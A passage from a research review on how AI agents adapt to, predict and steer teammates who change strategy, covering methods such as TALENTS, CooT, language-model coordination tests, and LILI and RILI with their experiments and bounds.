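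In the same idealised case, but with these settings and 11 types, the correct type's weight never rises above about 13%, against roughly 9% for each of the others, and a new type takes the lead two steps after a switch. A narrow lead is enough because the agent responds only to the leading type. In practice, it follows whichever type best explains the partner's last few moves.

Over T steps, fixed share's tracking regret grows at most in proportion to √(T · (m ln K + m ln(T/m))), provided that α suits the number of switches. For a 2,400-step game with 11 types, allowing for one switch raises this bound by a little over a third. The TALENTS paper takes the bound to mean that, with an unfamiliar partner, the agent will do no worse than its response to the closest familiar strategy. But the bound covers only how well the agent predicts the partner's actions. A type that predicts a new partner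 quite well could still lead the agent to the wrong response.

### How well TALENTS works

The researchers tested TALENTS with 12 partners that it had not met in training. They compared it with two other agents. GAMMA also trains with partners from a generative model but doesn't sort them into types, and the "best response" agent trains directly with the original population. These are the average scores when all three learned from the population with different preferences:

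| | Open | Hallway | Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TALENTS** | 842 | 643 | 648 | 57 |
| **GAMMA** | 574 | 513 | 388 | 48 |
| **Best response** | 470 | 454 | 640 | 79 |

TALENTS had the highest average on three of the four layouts, and it did so again with two other training populations. Some of the leads are small. On Ring, it leads the best-response agent by 7 points, with standard errors of 17 and 28. The table also shows TALENTS under favourable conditions, because the test partners had the same kind of built-in preferences as the training partners. When it learned from the other two populations, it scored 710 and 721 on Open.

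Varying the number of clusters gives a rough idea of how much the types contribute. The agent scored 651 with a single cluster, which leaves nothing to infer, and 866 with 11. The score didn't rise steadily in between, reaching 702 with two clusters but only 620 with four. Scores were also lower with more than 11 clusters, such as 649 with 16.

A separate experiment tested switching directly by replacing the partner at step 1,200, halfway through the game, with one that had a different preference. The researchers ran TALENTS with fixed share and with exponential weights, leaving everything else the same. The version with exponential weights failed to update its belief to match the new partner and earned less in the second half, much as expected from the worked example. This is the clearest evidence that fixed share itself helps, since the agents in the other comparisons also differ in how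 they trained.

TALENTS also did well with people. The researchers recruited 119 participants online and assigned each to one of three layouts. Each participant played a four-minute game with each of three agents, in random order, with the agents slowed to a human pace. Team scores differed significantly between agents (F(2,166) = 5.76, p = .003), and TALENTS scored higher than both of the others. The degrees of freedom imply that this analysis included about 86 people after the researchers removed inactive players. These statistics also imply that the choice of agent accounted for about 6% of the relevant variation in scores, a modest effect. Players rated TALENTS above the best-response agent for fluency and trust.

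The human study didn't control whether or when people changed strategy. It shows that the full method works better with people than the alternatives do, but not how much of that benefit comes from noticing switches.

The exception is Forced Coordination, where the best-response agent beat TALENTS with all three training populations, for example by 79 to 57. The researchers think this is because the layout already fixes who does what, while training with a wide range of partners leaves TALENTS less competent at the basic task. Many of the generated partners are unskilled or unhelpful, and on this layout a bad partner means no soup and therefore no reward to learn from. The training program also chooses difficult partners more often, which makes reward even scarcer. The researchers haven't tested this explanation separately, but it fits the low scores of GAMMA, which trains on similarly varied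 partners.

### Sounding an alarm

*Change-point detection* is the task of finding when the pattern in a stream of data changes. An agent that detects a change can discard the earlier evidence all at once instead of gradually giving it less weight. The detector's sensitivity is hard to set because reducing false alarms makes it more likely to detect a real change late or miss it.

Ravula and colleagues studied both problems in a hunting game where two predators must capture the same one of six stationary prey. A teammate's type is the prey it is chasing. At each step, the agent calculates how probable the teammate's move was under each of the six types. These probabilities are plotted as an image, with time along one side and types along the other, and form a bright line that breaks when the teammate changes its target. The researchers trained an image-recognition network to find the break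 and identify the types before and after it. The agent then restarts its belief about the teammate's type from that point.

The network was much more accurate with a longer window. It was right 88% of the time when it saw the last 20 steps, 72% with 16 steps, 53% with 14, and only 22% with 10. But the network checks for a change at the middle of its window, so a 20-step window delays detection by about 10 steps.

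When the agent's switch detector used a window of 14 or 10 steps, the pair took longer to catch their prey than when the agent had no detector and used plain Bayesian updating. To measure the effect of false alarms, the researchers also ran the same detectors with a teammate that never changed strategy. The 20-step detector did no harm, but the two shortest windows again slowed the pair down.

That method needs to know the possible types. A detector that watches only the team's reward doesn't. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva built one in September 2026 for the game in which a speaker guides a listener to a coloured landmark. It averages the rewards of the last eight episodes and tracks how sharply this average has been changing. Then it compares the ten latest values with a sample of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

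D = largest gap between the two cumulative distributions

The alarm sounds when D exceeds √(−ln(0.0002)/10), which is about 0.92. D can't exceed 1, so the alarm sounds only if the recent values barely overlap with the earlier ones.

Here is how the full detector compared with two simpler versions when the landmarks changed colour after 20,000 episodes:

| What the test watches | Episodes until first alarm after the change | False alarms before the change |
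|---|---|---|
| Raw rewards | 4,178 (missed in two of three runs) | 0.3 |
| Averaged rewards | 52 | 300 |
| Changes in averaged rewards (full detector) | 262 | 8 |

The 52-episode delay is weak evidence that the detector responded to the change. It went off 300 times in 20,000 episodes, or about once every 67, so it would probably have gone off soon after the change by chance. The full detector gave a false alarm about once every 2,400 episodes, so its much shorter delay of 262 episodes suggests that it did respond to the change. When the researchers changed the reward rule instead, the delay was 251 episodes, but it varied greatly between runs.

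These results come from three runs of each experiment, and small adjustments had large effects. Averaging over ten episodes instead of eight raised the delay to 1,100. The experiments also tested changes in the task, not switches by a partner. The detector only recorded alarms without acting on them, so the experiments don't show how much a false alarm would harm a working team.

Even so, they suggest why rewards are a slow signal. An episode gives one number, which also depends on luck and everyone's skill, whereas a partner's actions give new evidence at every step. Rewards can be informative when success depends heavily on knowing the partner. PACE, the agent described earlier that clears its memory when its rewards suggest a change, plays with partners who touch only the ingredients they like and otherwise stand still. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* adds a training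 reward for actions that help identify the partner. Without this reward, PACE's success rate with unchanging partners fell from 0.553 to 0.173. PACE has to explore again after clearing its memory, so a false alarm erases what it had learned about its partner.

PACE is meant to learn over several episodes, and it does poorly when it has only one. In a preliminary comparison across the TALENTS layouts, PACE averaged 313 points and TALENTS averaged 606. E3T came closest to TALENTS, with an average of 549. It learns to predict its partner's next moves while practising with a noisy copy of itself.

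### Adapting without an alarm

A network that takes the recent history of play as input can change its behaviour as that history changes, without separately detecting whether a switch has occurred. *Fast Teammate Adaptation in the Presence of Sudden Policy Change* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduces Fastap, a method of this kind for teammates who may change several times within one episode.

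Fastap first trains varied groups of teammates and sorts them into clusters. A new group joins an existing cluster if that cluster predicts its behaviour well, and otherwise starts a new one. The assignment somewhat favours large clusters. A network then learns to turn the history of play into a short list of numbers that identifies the cluster. Training pushes these numbers to settle as early in the episode as possible and to differ between clusters. During training, this network has access to the whole game. Each agent also has its own network, which receives only that agent's observations and learns to produce matching numbers.

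The main test used *level-based foraging*, a game in which agents can collect a piece of food only if their combined levels are at least as high as the food's. When teammates stayed the same, Fastap's average return was 0.642 and the best competitor's was 0.637. When teammates changed every five to eight steps, Fastap's return dropped to 0.562 and the next best method's to 0.415. Without the clustering step, Fastap's return was 0.400.

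Fastap scored only 0.384 when changes came every three steps. When the gap between changes varied from two to nine steps, it came second, with an average of 0.484 against 0.514 for a method called ESCP. Both averages varied by about 0.3 between runs, so the difference means little. Fastap doesn't explicitly flag changes, so it has no false alarm rate. A rough equivalent is how much its internal numbers fluctuate while the teammates stay the same, and the researchers' plots show them staying fairly flat. Without clustering they were less stable, because the network kept treating similar teammates as different. *CooT* (2025), which adapts by reading the record of play, measures delay more directly by counting the episodes until the agent earns as much as it would have with the new partner all along.

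An agent may also learn only one way of cooperating. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the single action with the best average result, even when several actions would be good, such as passing the ball or shooting. *PADiff* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a *diffusion policy*, which starts from a random action and refines it over several steps into one that suits the situation. Different random starts can lead to different good actions, so the agent retains several ways of cooperating.

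The policy also takes in a window of recent states. During training, it has to predict the reward the team will collect and the state the game will reach some steps later. Both depend on what the teammates are trying to do, so the network has to pick up signs of their intentions to predict well. It stops making these predictions after training. Removing either one from training lowered the agent's scores.

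On average, PADiff's returns were 35.25% higher than those of the methods it was compared with, across Overcooked, level-based foraging and a hunting game. This is good evidence that it copes with unfamiliar teammates, but weaker evidence that it copes with a teammate switching strategy, because the main results average over teammates drawn from a test pool and don't measure how long the agent takes to recover after a switch.

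The best recent results in Overcooked come from programs written by language models rather than from neural networks trained for the task. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a description of the game and two hours to write a program that would play well with strangers. The models could test a program only by having it play with a copy of itself. The finished programs ran without further help from the models.

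Two layouts in a newer version of the game, Overcooked V2, require the cooks to work out a convention during play. The researchers paired programs from separate runs of the same method. The best average scores from earlier methods on these layouts were 6 and 23, while programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 172 and 218. Some of the programs have explicit rules for checking whether the partner has departed from an established convention and, if so, trying to establish a new one. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its programs against. But programs from the same model may share habits that make them easy partners for each other. Pairings of programs by different models still beat the earlier methods, although some scored lower than when a program played with a copy of itself.

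### When the partner wants something else

All of these agents assume that a partner who switches strategy still shares their goal, so the right response is always some form of help. But helping may be pointless if the partner's goal has changed. For example, an agent rewarded only for soup gains nothing by waiting at the pot for a partner who now wants only salad.

Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, study how an agent can tell when cooperation is worthwhile. Each agent is rewarded for some goals and not others. Certain goals need two agents, while others are achievable alone but pay less. The goals worth pursuing are

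worthwhile goals = agent's goals ∩ (teammates' goals ∪ goals achievable alone)

The agent's goals may overlap with its teammate's fully, partly or not at all. The agent might mistakenly pursue a goal that earns it no reward. It might also cooperate too much, by pursuing a joint goal that its teammate doesn't share, or too little, by settling for a solo goal when a better joint one is available.

Their method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from carrying it out. The agent learns how to reach each goal by imitating recorded play, since the way to collect an apple is the same whoever wants it. It then uses reinforcement learning to learn which goal to choose with a given teammate. The researchers tested it in a version of level-based foraging with three kinds of fruit, where each agent is rewarded for only some of them. GRILL pursued worthwhile goals over 90% of the time and earned more reward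 than the three comparison methods. It almost never pursued a joint goal that its teammate didn't share, but it cooperated too little when their goals did overlap, and was slightly worse at this than the other methods.

Agents found it harder to avoid cooperating too much in a simpler game. Two agents earn a full point by meeting in a corner that both value, or 0.2 points by going to the centre alone. When there was no corner that both valued, agents using every method sometimes waited in a corner for a teammate who had no reason to come. A standard reinforcement learner chose the centre less than 30% of the time.

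In both games, the teammate displays a noisy cue to its goals, which stay the same throughout an episode. The agent therefore has to infer these goals but doesn't have to notice a change. A second version of GRILL also learns to predict the teammate's actions. This raised the average return in the foraging game by only 5.5% when the cue was clear, but by 95.2% when it was very noisy and by 142.6% when there was no cue and the agent could rely only on the teammate's behaviour.

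## Can sequence models and language models adapt to a partner from the record of play?

A *sequence model* is a neural network that takes in an ordered list, such as the words of a text or the moves of a game, and predicts what comes next. An agent built on one can use the whole record of its games with a partner as input. The network's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during play, but the agent's behaviour changes as the record grows. Researchers call this *in-context adaptation*.

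One alternative to in-context adaptation is to keep training the network's weights during play, but this usually takes far more games than a new partner will play. In one comparison in *CooT*, an agent averaged 56.3 points with 50 episodes of extra training with each new partner, and 56.2 without it. Another alternative is to choose among stored types, as TALENTS does, but the agent then needs a list of types before it meets the partner. In-context adaptation needs no explicit list, though the partners in the training data still limit what the network can infer.

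### Learning the best reply from examples

CooT, short for Coordination Transformer, is an Overcooked agent that adapts in this way. It uses a *transformer*, the kind of sequence model that most language models are built on.

The researchers first trained partners with hidden preferences. One partner might gain 10 extra points for picking up an onion, and another might lose 20 for picking up a dish. They trained a second agent alongside each partner to play as well as possible with it. They kept 36 of these pairs and recorded their games.

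Each training example has three parts. The context, C, is a record of five games by one pair. The query, s, is a kitchen state drawn separately from the recorded games, so the network can't succeed just by continuing the sequence. The target, â, is the action that the pair's expert would take in that state. Training minimises

−log p(â | s, C)

over 315,000 such examples. A network that did this perfectly would output

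p(a | s, C) = Σ P(k | C) · πₖ(a | s), summed over the training partners k

where πₖ is the expert's policy for partner k. Suppose the context makes a chopper nine times as likely as a plater, and the right move is to fetch a plate for the chopper or a knife for the plater. The ideal network would then fetch a plate with probability 0.9. It acts as if it had beliefs about types, although nobody programmed those beliefs in. It gets no training in exploration, because it copies experts who had already learned to play with their partners.

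CooT starts with an empty context for each new partner, adds each finished game to it, and keeps only the five most recent. Across five layouts, CooT averaged 68.8 points with unfamiliar partners, compared with 56.3 for the best alternative. Its advantage was large on a ring-shaped layout with several recipes (46.0 against 30.2), but it had none on the same layout with one recipe.

CooT still did best with people on that simpler layout. Each of 36 participants played eight games in a row with each of four agents. Teams with CooT averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for the next best agent, and half of the participants chose it as their favourite. Participants rated it only slightly more adaptive than the runner-up, at 3.1 against 2.9.

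### How long a switch takes

The researchers tested switching by having CooT play several episodes with one partner and then replacing that partner with another. An "active" partner lost points for standing still, a "still" partner gained points for it, and a "dish-averse" partner lost points for picking up dishes. The table gives the number of episodes CooT needed to reach its normal score with the new partner.

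| Old partner | New partner: active | New partner: still | New partner: dish-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Active** | – | 6 | 6 |
| **Still** | 5 | – | 2 |
| **Dish-averse** | 2 | 1 | – |

The average recovery took 3.67 episodes. But the context holds only five episodes, so after five episodes it contains nothing about the old partner. The three slowest recoveries took about as long as replacing the whole record. Only the three fast ones suggest that CooT can use a record that mixes two partners well. CooT did not practice this in training, since all five episodes in a training context come from the same pair.

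Scores fell when the researchers extended the context beyond five games, a drop they attribute to outdated evidence. They had already hidden parts of the context during training to bias the network toward recent games.

CooT is also slow to adapt because it adds a game to its context only when the game ends. Until then, it has only the last few states to go on. If the partner switches strategy halfway through a game, CooT plays the rest of it largely on old information. It then starts the next game with four records of the old strategy and one that mixes the two. In games of 400 steps, a common length, 3.67 episodes is nearly 1,500 steps, and CooT would never catch up with a partner who changes strategy every game.

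The delay comes from how CooT stores its record, and other sequence models can adapt within an episode. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which each round entered the record immediately. Half of the training games were against another learner. The other half were against simple programs with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which opponent they faced.

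An agent trained only against the simple programs learned to identify its opponent and move to the best reply within a single game. The opponents never changed their rules, so this is evidence that the agent can identify a fixed opponent quickly. It could take longer to adjust to an opponent that switched rules. When Weis and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to exploit its adaptation and push it into cooperating on unfair terms.

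### Partners unlike those in training

CooT's test partners were new to it, but they had the same kind of hidden-reward training as its practice partners. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. They trained sequence models on games with 80 partners trained by reinforcement learning, then tested the models with partners that followed hand-written rules. The game was Overcooked V2, where each cook sees only a small area of the kitchen.

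CooT builds on one of their methods, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. Another, Algorithm Distillation, trains a network on records of an agent improving from beginner to expert, in the hope that the network will keep improving when it continues such a record. With unfamiliar partners on familiar layouts, the two methods averaged 7.4 and 8.1 points, and an agent that moved at random averaged 7.4. Scores stayed flat from one game to the next. Larger networks, longer records and direct information about the partner's actions didn't reliably fix this.

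Many of the test partners left little room for improvement, so these results are weaker evidence against the two methods than they seem. On four of the six layouts, the most capable partners earned 35 to 40 points even with a random teammate, and the most that any agent earned was 40. On the same layouts, neither method scored above zero with the two least cooperative kinds of partner. But on one of the other two layouts, both methods hindered their partners, scoring lower than random play with every kind of partner.

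Jing and colleagues didn't test CooT, and CooT's results with people suggest that it can cope with some partners unlike those it trained with. Still, giving a network the record of play isn't enough to make it adapt.

### Language models that work well alone

A language model is a sequence model trained mostly on text. It might adapt to a partner from a written account of the game so far, without any training on that game. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that solve a problem alone can also solve it with a partner.

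The problem was a six-by-six maze. Each of two agents received a map with about half of the squares hidden, and together the maps showed everything. The agents could talk freely for up to 50 turns but had to agree on every move. Another model then extracted the agreed route from the conversation. The score was

(a − b) / a

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go from the last valid position. A pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step maze would score 0.75.

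The researchers tested 32 models, including GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3. Each model first solved mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both half-maps. The second condition separates the difficulty of combining two maps from the difficulty of working with someone else. Each model then worked with a copy of itself, and nearly all did worse than they had alone, including some that could solve almost every maze by themselves. Some small models were made by *distillation*, which trains them on a larger model's outputs, and their performance often dropped especially sharply.

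Some failures were basic misunderstandings. In one conversation, a copy of Grok 3 gave positions as row then column, and the other copy read them as column then row. Neither noticed at first, because the start and the goal each had a row number equal to its column number.

In pairs of different models, the score depended on who spoke first. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, they scored 0.77 if o3 spoke first and 0.62 if it spoke second. o3 usually opened by defining a coordinate system and asking for the missing squares, but when it went second it partly copied its partner's vaguer style. Even when o3 wrote only the opening message and was then replaced by another copy of the weaker model, that message helped the two weaker models considerably. The longer the weaker models had talked before o3 joined, the less it helped.

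Newer models show a similar split between working alone and working together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models in a survival game where teams gather materials, make tools and fight. Some goals require several players to act together or in quick succession. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary goals but only 4.2% for coordinated ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on coordinated goals, earning 17.5% compared with 13.8% for ordinary ones. Each of these teams was made up of copies of a single model. In early tests with teams of different models, performance on ordinary goals improved but coordination got worse.

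### Is it inference or conversation?

An agent that can ask "Which dish are you making?" doesn't need to work out the answer from its partner's movements. Success in these tests could therefore come from conversation, with little inference about the partner's strategy. The maze experiment can't rule this out, because the agents have to talk to exchange their maps. *TeamGym* (2026) also compares one fully informed model with a team that shares the same information, using legal, financial, medical and software problems. The comparison measures what is lost in communication but doesn't test inference from actions.

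When Tessera and colleagues removed different abilities from their agents, losing communication hurt coordination most. The most direct comparison is in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), where four small open models played the same repeated games with and without a one-sentence message beforehand. Players changed their action between consecutive rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Steadier players are easier to coordinate with, but they don't necessarily play better.

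Other experiments allow no conversation, so any adaptation has to come from what the agent observes. Biswas and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 in their three-recipe kitchen using ProAgent, a system in which a language model chooses the agent's next job. It succeeded every time with partners that stuck to one recipe. With adaptive partners who could make any dish, it succeeded in 89% of episodes, slightly more than the 82% for the agent trained with NestRL.

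This needs little inference, because the model can pick a recipe and let its partner follow. When each partner could make only some of the recipes, and the model had to find out which, its success rate fell to 33%. NestRL's agent, which had learned to pick up an ingredient as a test and watch how quickly its partner responded, reached 77%. GPT-6.1 did learn something from the record, since its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode with a partner to 46% in the fifth. This slow improvement is probably the clearest sign here of a language model adapting to a partner's actions alone.

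Reacting to a partner is easier than finding the best reply. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, a player can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the total ends below 120, everyone may lose what they have left. The models saw every past contribution but couldn't talk.

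In some games, the other five players followed a script. If they always gave 4, the pool would reach 200 without the model, so its best reply was to give nothing. If they always gave 0, the target was out of reach, so giving nothing was again the best reply. No model did so consistently in either case. The models played only 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all 186 the best reply was an equal share, which most models tended to give anyway.

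Some early giving is a reasonable way to find out what the others will do, but giving after the outcome is settled is harder to justify. With the generous partners, Grok 4.20 gave another 16.2 units on average after that point, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave nothing more. The models had to add up the pool themselves and may have made mistakes. For all the models except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained most of the variation in how much they gave, so they were responding to their partners, though not in the way that would have earned them the most.

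Asking a model to predict its partner may even make cooperation worse. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026) had a simulated person and a robot, each controlled by a language model, do household tasks together without exchanging messages. The researchers varied whether each agent could see what its partner was doing, whether the two automatically shared object locations when in the same room, and whether each had to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own.

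Seeing the partner reduced unnecessary work for all four models tested: two versions of Llama 3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. Sharing locations cut the time taken by up to 25%. Predicting the partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. The prediction prompts also described the partner's possible actions, and this extra text may have contributed to the drop. But even with complete knowledge of the house, the Llama models got the type of the partner's next action wrong more than half the time, so acting on their predictions could easily be worse than reacting to what the partner does.

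### When the partner changes midway

Recognising a change in a partner is only useful if the agent then acts differently. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, studied this in Overcooked, with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 choosing jobs such as chopping or washing up. The agents could watch their partners but not talk to them. The researchers measured how often an agent correctly identified its partner's current job but still chose or continued a job that didn't fit with it. ProAgent did this at 41% of such decision points on the Open layout. The model often kept working on a plan it had made before its partner changed jobs.

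Their solution adds a small statistical program that uses Bayes' rule to maintain a belief about the partner's job. Before updating this belief, the program checks how well it predicts the partner's latest moves, because an updated belief might already fit the surprising moves and hide the contradiction. If the old belief predicts them badly, and it was stable and confident, the program interrupts the language model and prompts it for a new plan.

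This cut the rate of mismatched choices from 41% to 20%, although the agent identified its partner's job only slightly more often (79%, up from 78%). With partners who favoured plating and washing up, the average score on the Open layout rose from 732 to 1,533. An agent that replanned every ten steps scored almost as well, at 1,490, but needed 43 new plans per game instead of two.

With GPT-4o, the improved agent still scored lower than TALENTS in seven of nine combinations of layout and partner group. Switching to GPT-5.2 raised its score in four of the nine and lowered it in four. The partners also changed less than a person might. Each moved between jobs during a game but kept the same underlying preferences.

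*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested a more hidden kind of change, using software tools in place of partners. Several tools could do the same task, and partway through a session the reliable ones changed without notice. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying their choices. Weaker models often left out the reliable tools altogether. The strongest kept using them, but alongside the others. Calling several tools is a sensible hedge when each call takes little effort, but an agent can't hedge this way when it can do only one task at a time, such as a cook who has to choose between making soup and making salad.

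GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 are well behind the best models of late 2026. GPT-6.1 is the newest model in any of these tests with partners, and its partners adapted to its choices but did not switch strategy on their own partway through. The tests therefore do not show how well the latest models would recover from such a switch.

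## How can a learner predict and steer its partner's next strategy?

Most of the agents described so far adjust to a switch after it has begun. If a partner changes strategy by a regular rule (its latent dynamics), an agent can learn the rule and prepare for the next strategy before the interaction starts. It can also act so that the partner moves to a strategy that suits the agent.

### Learning the rule from experience

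In 2020 Xie and colleagues built LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), a method for predicting and steering a partner's next strategy. In one simulated test, the agent has to overtake another car, whose driver moves into the lane the agent used in their previous encounter. An agent that repeats whatever worked last time will therefore crash, while one that has learned this rule can pick a free lane.

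LILI trains three neural networks together. The first, an encoder, takes the record of the last interaction and turns it into z, a list of eight numbers that stands for the partner's strategy in the next interaction. Nobody can give the encoder the right answer, because the agent never observes that strategy. A decoder solves this problem. It receives z along with the agent's state and action at each step of the next interaction, and it has to predict the state and reward that follow. Training maximises

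Σᵢ Σₜ log p(next state, reward | state, action, τᵢ₋₁)

where i counts interactions, t counts steps within one, and τᵢ₋₁ is the record of the previous interaction. If z contains nothing about the other driver's lane, the decoder can't tell which moves will end in a collision. Its errors then push the encoder to include the lane in z. The eight numbers don't have to match any description a person would give of the partner, as long as they contain whatever affects the agent's own experience.

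The third network is the policy, which chooses actions from the current state and z. In the simpler of two driving simulations, LILI learned to pass safely about as quickly as an agent that was told which lane the other car would take. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an ordinary reinforcement learner with no model of its partner, could only vary its lane without predicting the other car's, and it succeeded about half the time.

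### Steering without a reward for it

LILI's policy maximises reward across the whole series of interactions:

Σᵢ γⁱ · E[Σₜ R(sₜ, zᵢ)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later interactions less weight. The agent's actions in one interaction affect the partner's strategy in the next, so an action that leads to a more convenient strategy earns more reward later. Training reinforces such actions even though the formula has no term for influence.

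Xie and colleagues show this with a hidden target on a circle. The agent has 50 steps to get close to the target, and it loses more reward the farther away it is. Before the next interaction, the target moves about a thirtieth of the way round the circle, clockwise if the agent finished inside the circle and anticlockwise if it finished outside. The agent always starts off-centre, so some parts of the circle are closer to it than others.

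An earlier method, LILAC, assumes that the agent doesn't affect how its partner changes. It moved to the centre of the circle, which is never very far from the target. A version of LILI that maximised reward only for the current interaction went straight to the target every time, wherever it was. The full version stopped short of the target or overshot it, to keep the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point.

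A made-up example shows why missing on purpose can be worthwhile. Suppose an agent loses 1 point when it reaches a nearby target, 2 points when it reaches one at an average distance, and an extra 0.2 points when it misses deliberately. An agent that counts only the current interaction reaches the target, loses 1 point, and lets the target move away. An agent that looks further ahead compares losing 1.2 points every time with losing 1 point now and 2 points every time afterwards. Trapping the target by missing gives a smaller total discounted loss whenever γ is above 0.2.

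This depends on whether the agent can learn the rule. LILI's average reward on the task was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent that knew where the target was and about −5 for SAC. Adding random variation as large as the target's steps lowered LILI's score to −1.72. When the target responded to where the agent had finished in most of the last five interactions, LILI scored −1.74. With eleven interactions instead of five, it scored −4.49, even though its encoder received all eleven records.

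### Air hockey against a robot and a person

Xie and colleagues then had two robot arms play air hockey. The agent tried to block shots from a striker that aimed left, middle or right. After each shot, the striker switched its aim away from where the agent had just been. Random movement blocked 18% of shots. SAC learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44% of its last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91%.

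The agent also got a bonus for blocking shots on the left. The striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, so it could aim left at most half the time. It aimed left 41% of the time against LILI and about a third of the time against the version that ignored later interactions. The average reward per shot was 1.15 with steering and 1.00 without.

Against one human expert, the version without steering blocked 29 of 40 shots and SAC blocked 18. The expert aimed away from the agent's last position, as the robot striker had. The result suggests that the agent can predict a person who follows a familiar rule, though it comes from only one person.

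This isn't evidence that LILI can steer people. The researchers found the steering version too brittle to use with people. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which worked against the robot but failed against people's less precise shots. The researchers had planned a study with at least ten participants, but pandemic restrictions kept them out of the laboratory until shortly before their deadline.

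### Partners who change in different ways

LILI assumes that every partner follows the same rule. Parekh and Losey (2022) dropped this assumption in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*. In their example, a person and a robot each add a coloured block to a tower, and the robot gets a higher reward when the blocks match. If the robot picks green, a helpful person may pick green next time, a competitive person may pick the block furthest from the green one, and someone who ignores the robot may take the next block in the row. The same interaction can lead to three different strategies, so an encoder given only the last interaction can't predict which one will follow.

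Their method, RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), adds a second latent variable, p, for the partner's rule:

zᵢ₊₁ = f_p(zᵢ, τᵢ)

RILI first encodes each of the last four interactions as a strategy. A second encoder infers p from the sequence of four strategies. A predictor then estimates the next strategy from p and the latest strategy and interaction. For example, if someone has taken the first four blocks in order, p should reflect that habit and the prediction should be the fifth block.

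RILI also gives the policy σ, a measure of uncertainty in both p and the predicted strategy. When σ is large, the robot can choose an action that works fairly well with several strategies, such as reaching for the middle block. When σ is small, it can commit to a block at the end of the row.

In a simulation based on the circle task, the partner's rule had a 1% chance of changing after each interaction, so the agent faced about 300 rules in 30,000 interactions. RILI performed almost as well as an agent that knew the partner's strategy, while LILI did no better than SAC. The researchers then stopped all learning and brought back the first five partners, and RILI still played well with them. But its score dropped when it faced four new rules suggested by people in an online survey, then recovered over 1,000 interactions, far more than most people would tolerate.

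### A guarantee for new partners

Parekh and Losey also give a bound on how badly RILI might do with partners it hasn't met. Let cost be the negative of reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average cost with new partners ≤ average cost with the N partners met + √[(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a simple starting distribution and RILI's learned distribution over z and p. This kind of result is called a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct").

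The bound is loose when N is small. With 40 partners and δ = 0.05, the square root is at least 0.26, about a quarter of the range of possible costs, even if the KL term is zero. With 1,000 partners it could fall to 0.06. The bound also holds only if new partners come from the same population as the old ones.

The derivation has another weakness. The original theorem concerns the weights that a network learns from data. Parekh and Losey replace those weights with z and p, which RILI infers from each partner's recent play. The networks that infer them also learn from the N partners, but the KL term doesn't account for how closely the networks fit those partners. The simulations therefore support the bound better than the proof does. After RILI trained with 10 to 40 partners, its average cost with 1,000 new partners stayed below the bound.

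### RILI with people

In the first user study, 22 people played a virtual game of tag, hiding anywhere on a circle while the agent tried to reach them. The agents started with no training and kept learning across participants for 15,000 rounds. An agent caught a person if it finished within half the circle's radius of them, and RILI did this 37% more often than LILI.

The researchers also tested whether the agent steered where people hid. The agent started in the upper half of the circle, so it gained when people hid there. People it didn't influence should have hidden there about half the time. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI.

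Both findings are less certain than the reported p-values (below 0.001) suggest. The test statistic for catches, Z = −12.8, is more extreme than 22 paired results could produce, so the test must have treated individual rounds as independent. Learning also carried over between participants, so the study effectively includes only one training run of each method. If everyone played about the same number of rounds, the last 1,000 rounds came from only two or three people. The results are a promising sign that RILI can steer people, but the study needs to be repeated.

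The second study used a real robot arm and the tower task. Both methods first trained for 10,000 interactions with simulated people who were competitive, collaborative or indifferent to the robot. Then 11 participants each played 30 interactions with each method. RILI matched the person's block more often than LILI did for 10 of the 11 participants. If the methods were equally good, this result would have about a 1% chance.

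LILI usually made the safe choice, reaching for the middle block 86.7% of the time, although the people playing with it chose that block only 33.6% of the time. RILI chose the middle block in 24% of interactions, close to the 22% for the people it played with. This is good evidence that practice with simulated partners can help a robot predict real people within minutes. But the researchers asked participants to keep to one pattern throughout, so the study didn't test whether RILI can detect when a person changes their rule. It also didn't test steering, as it measured how often the blocks matched.

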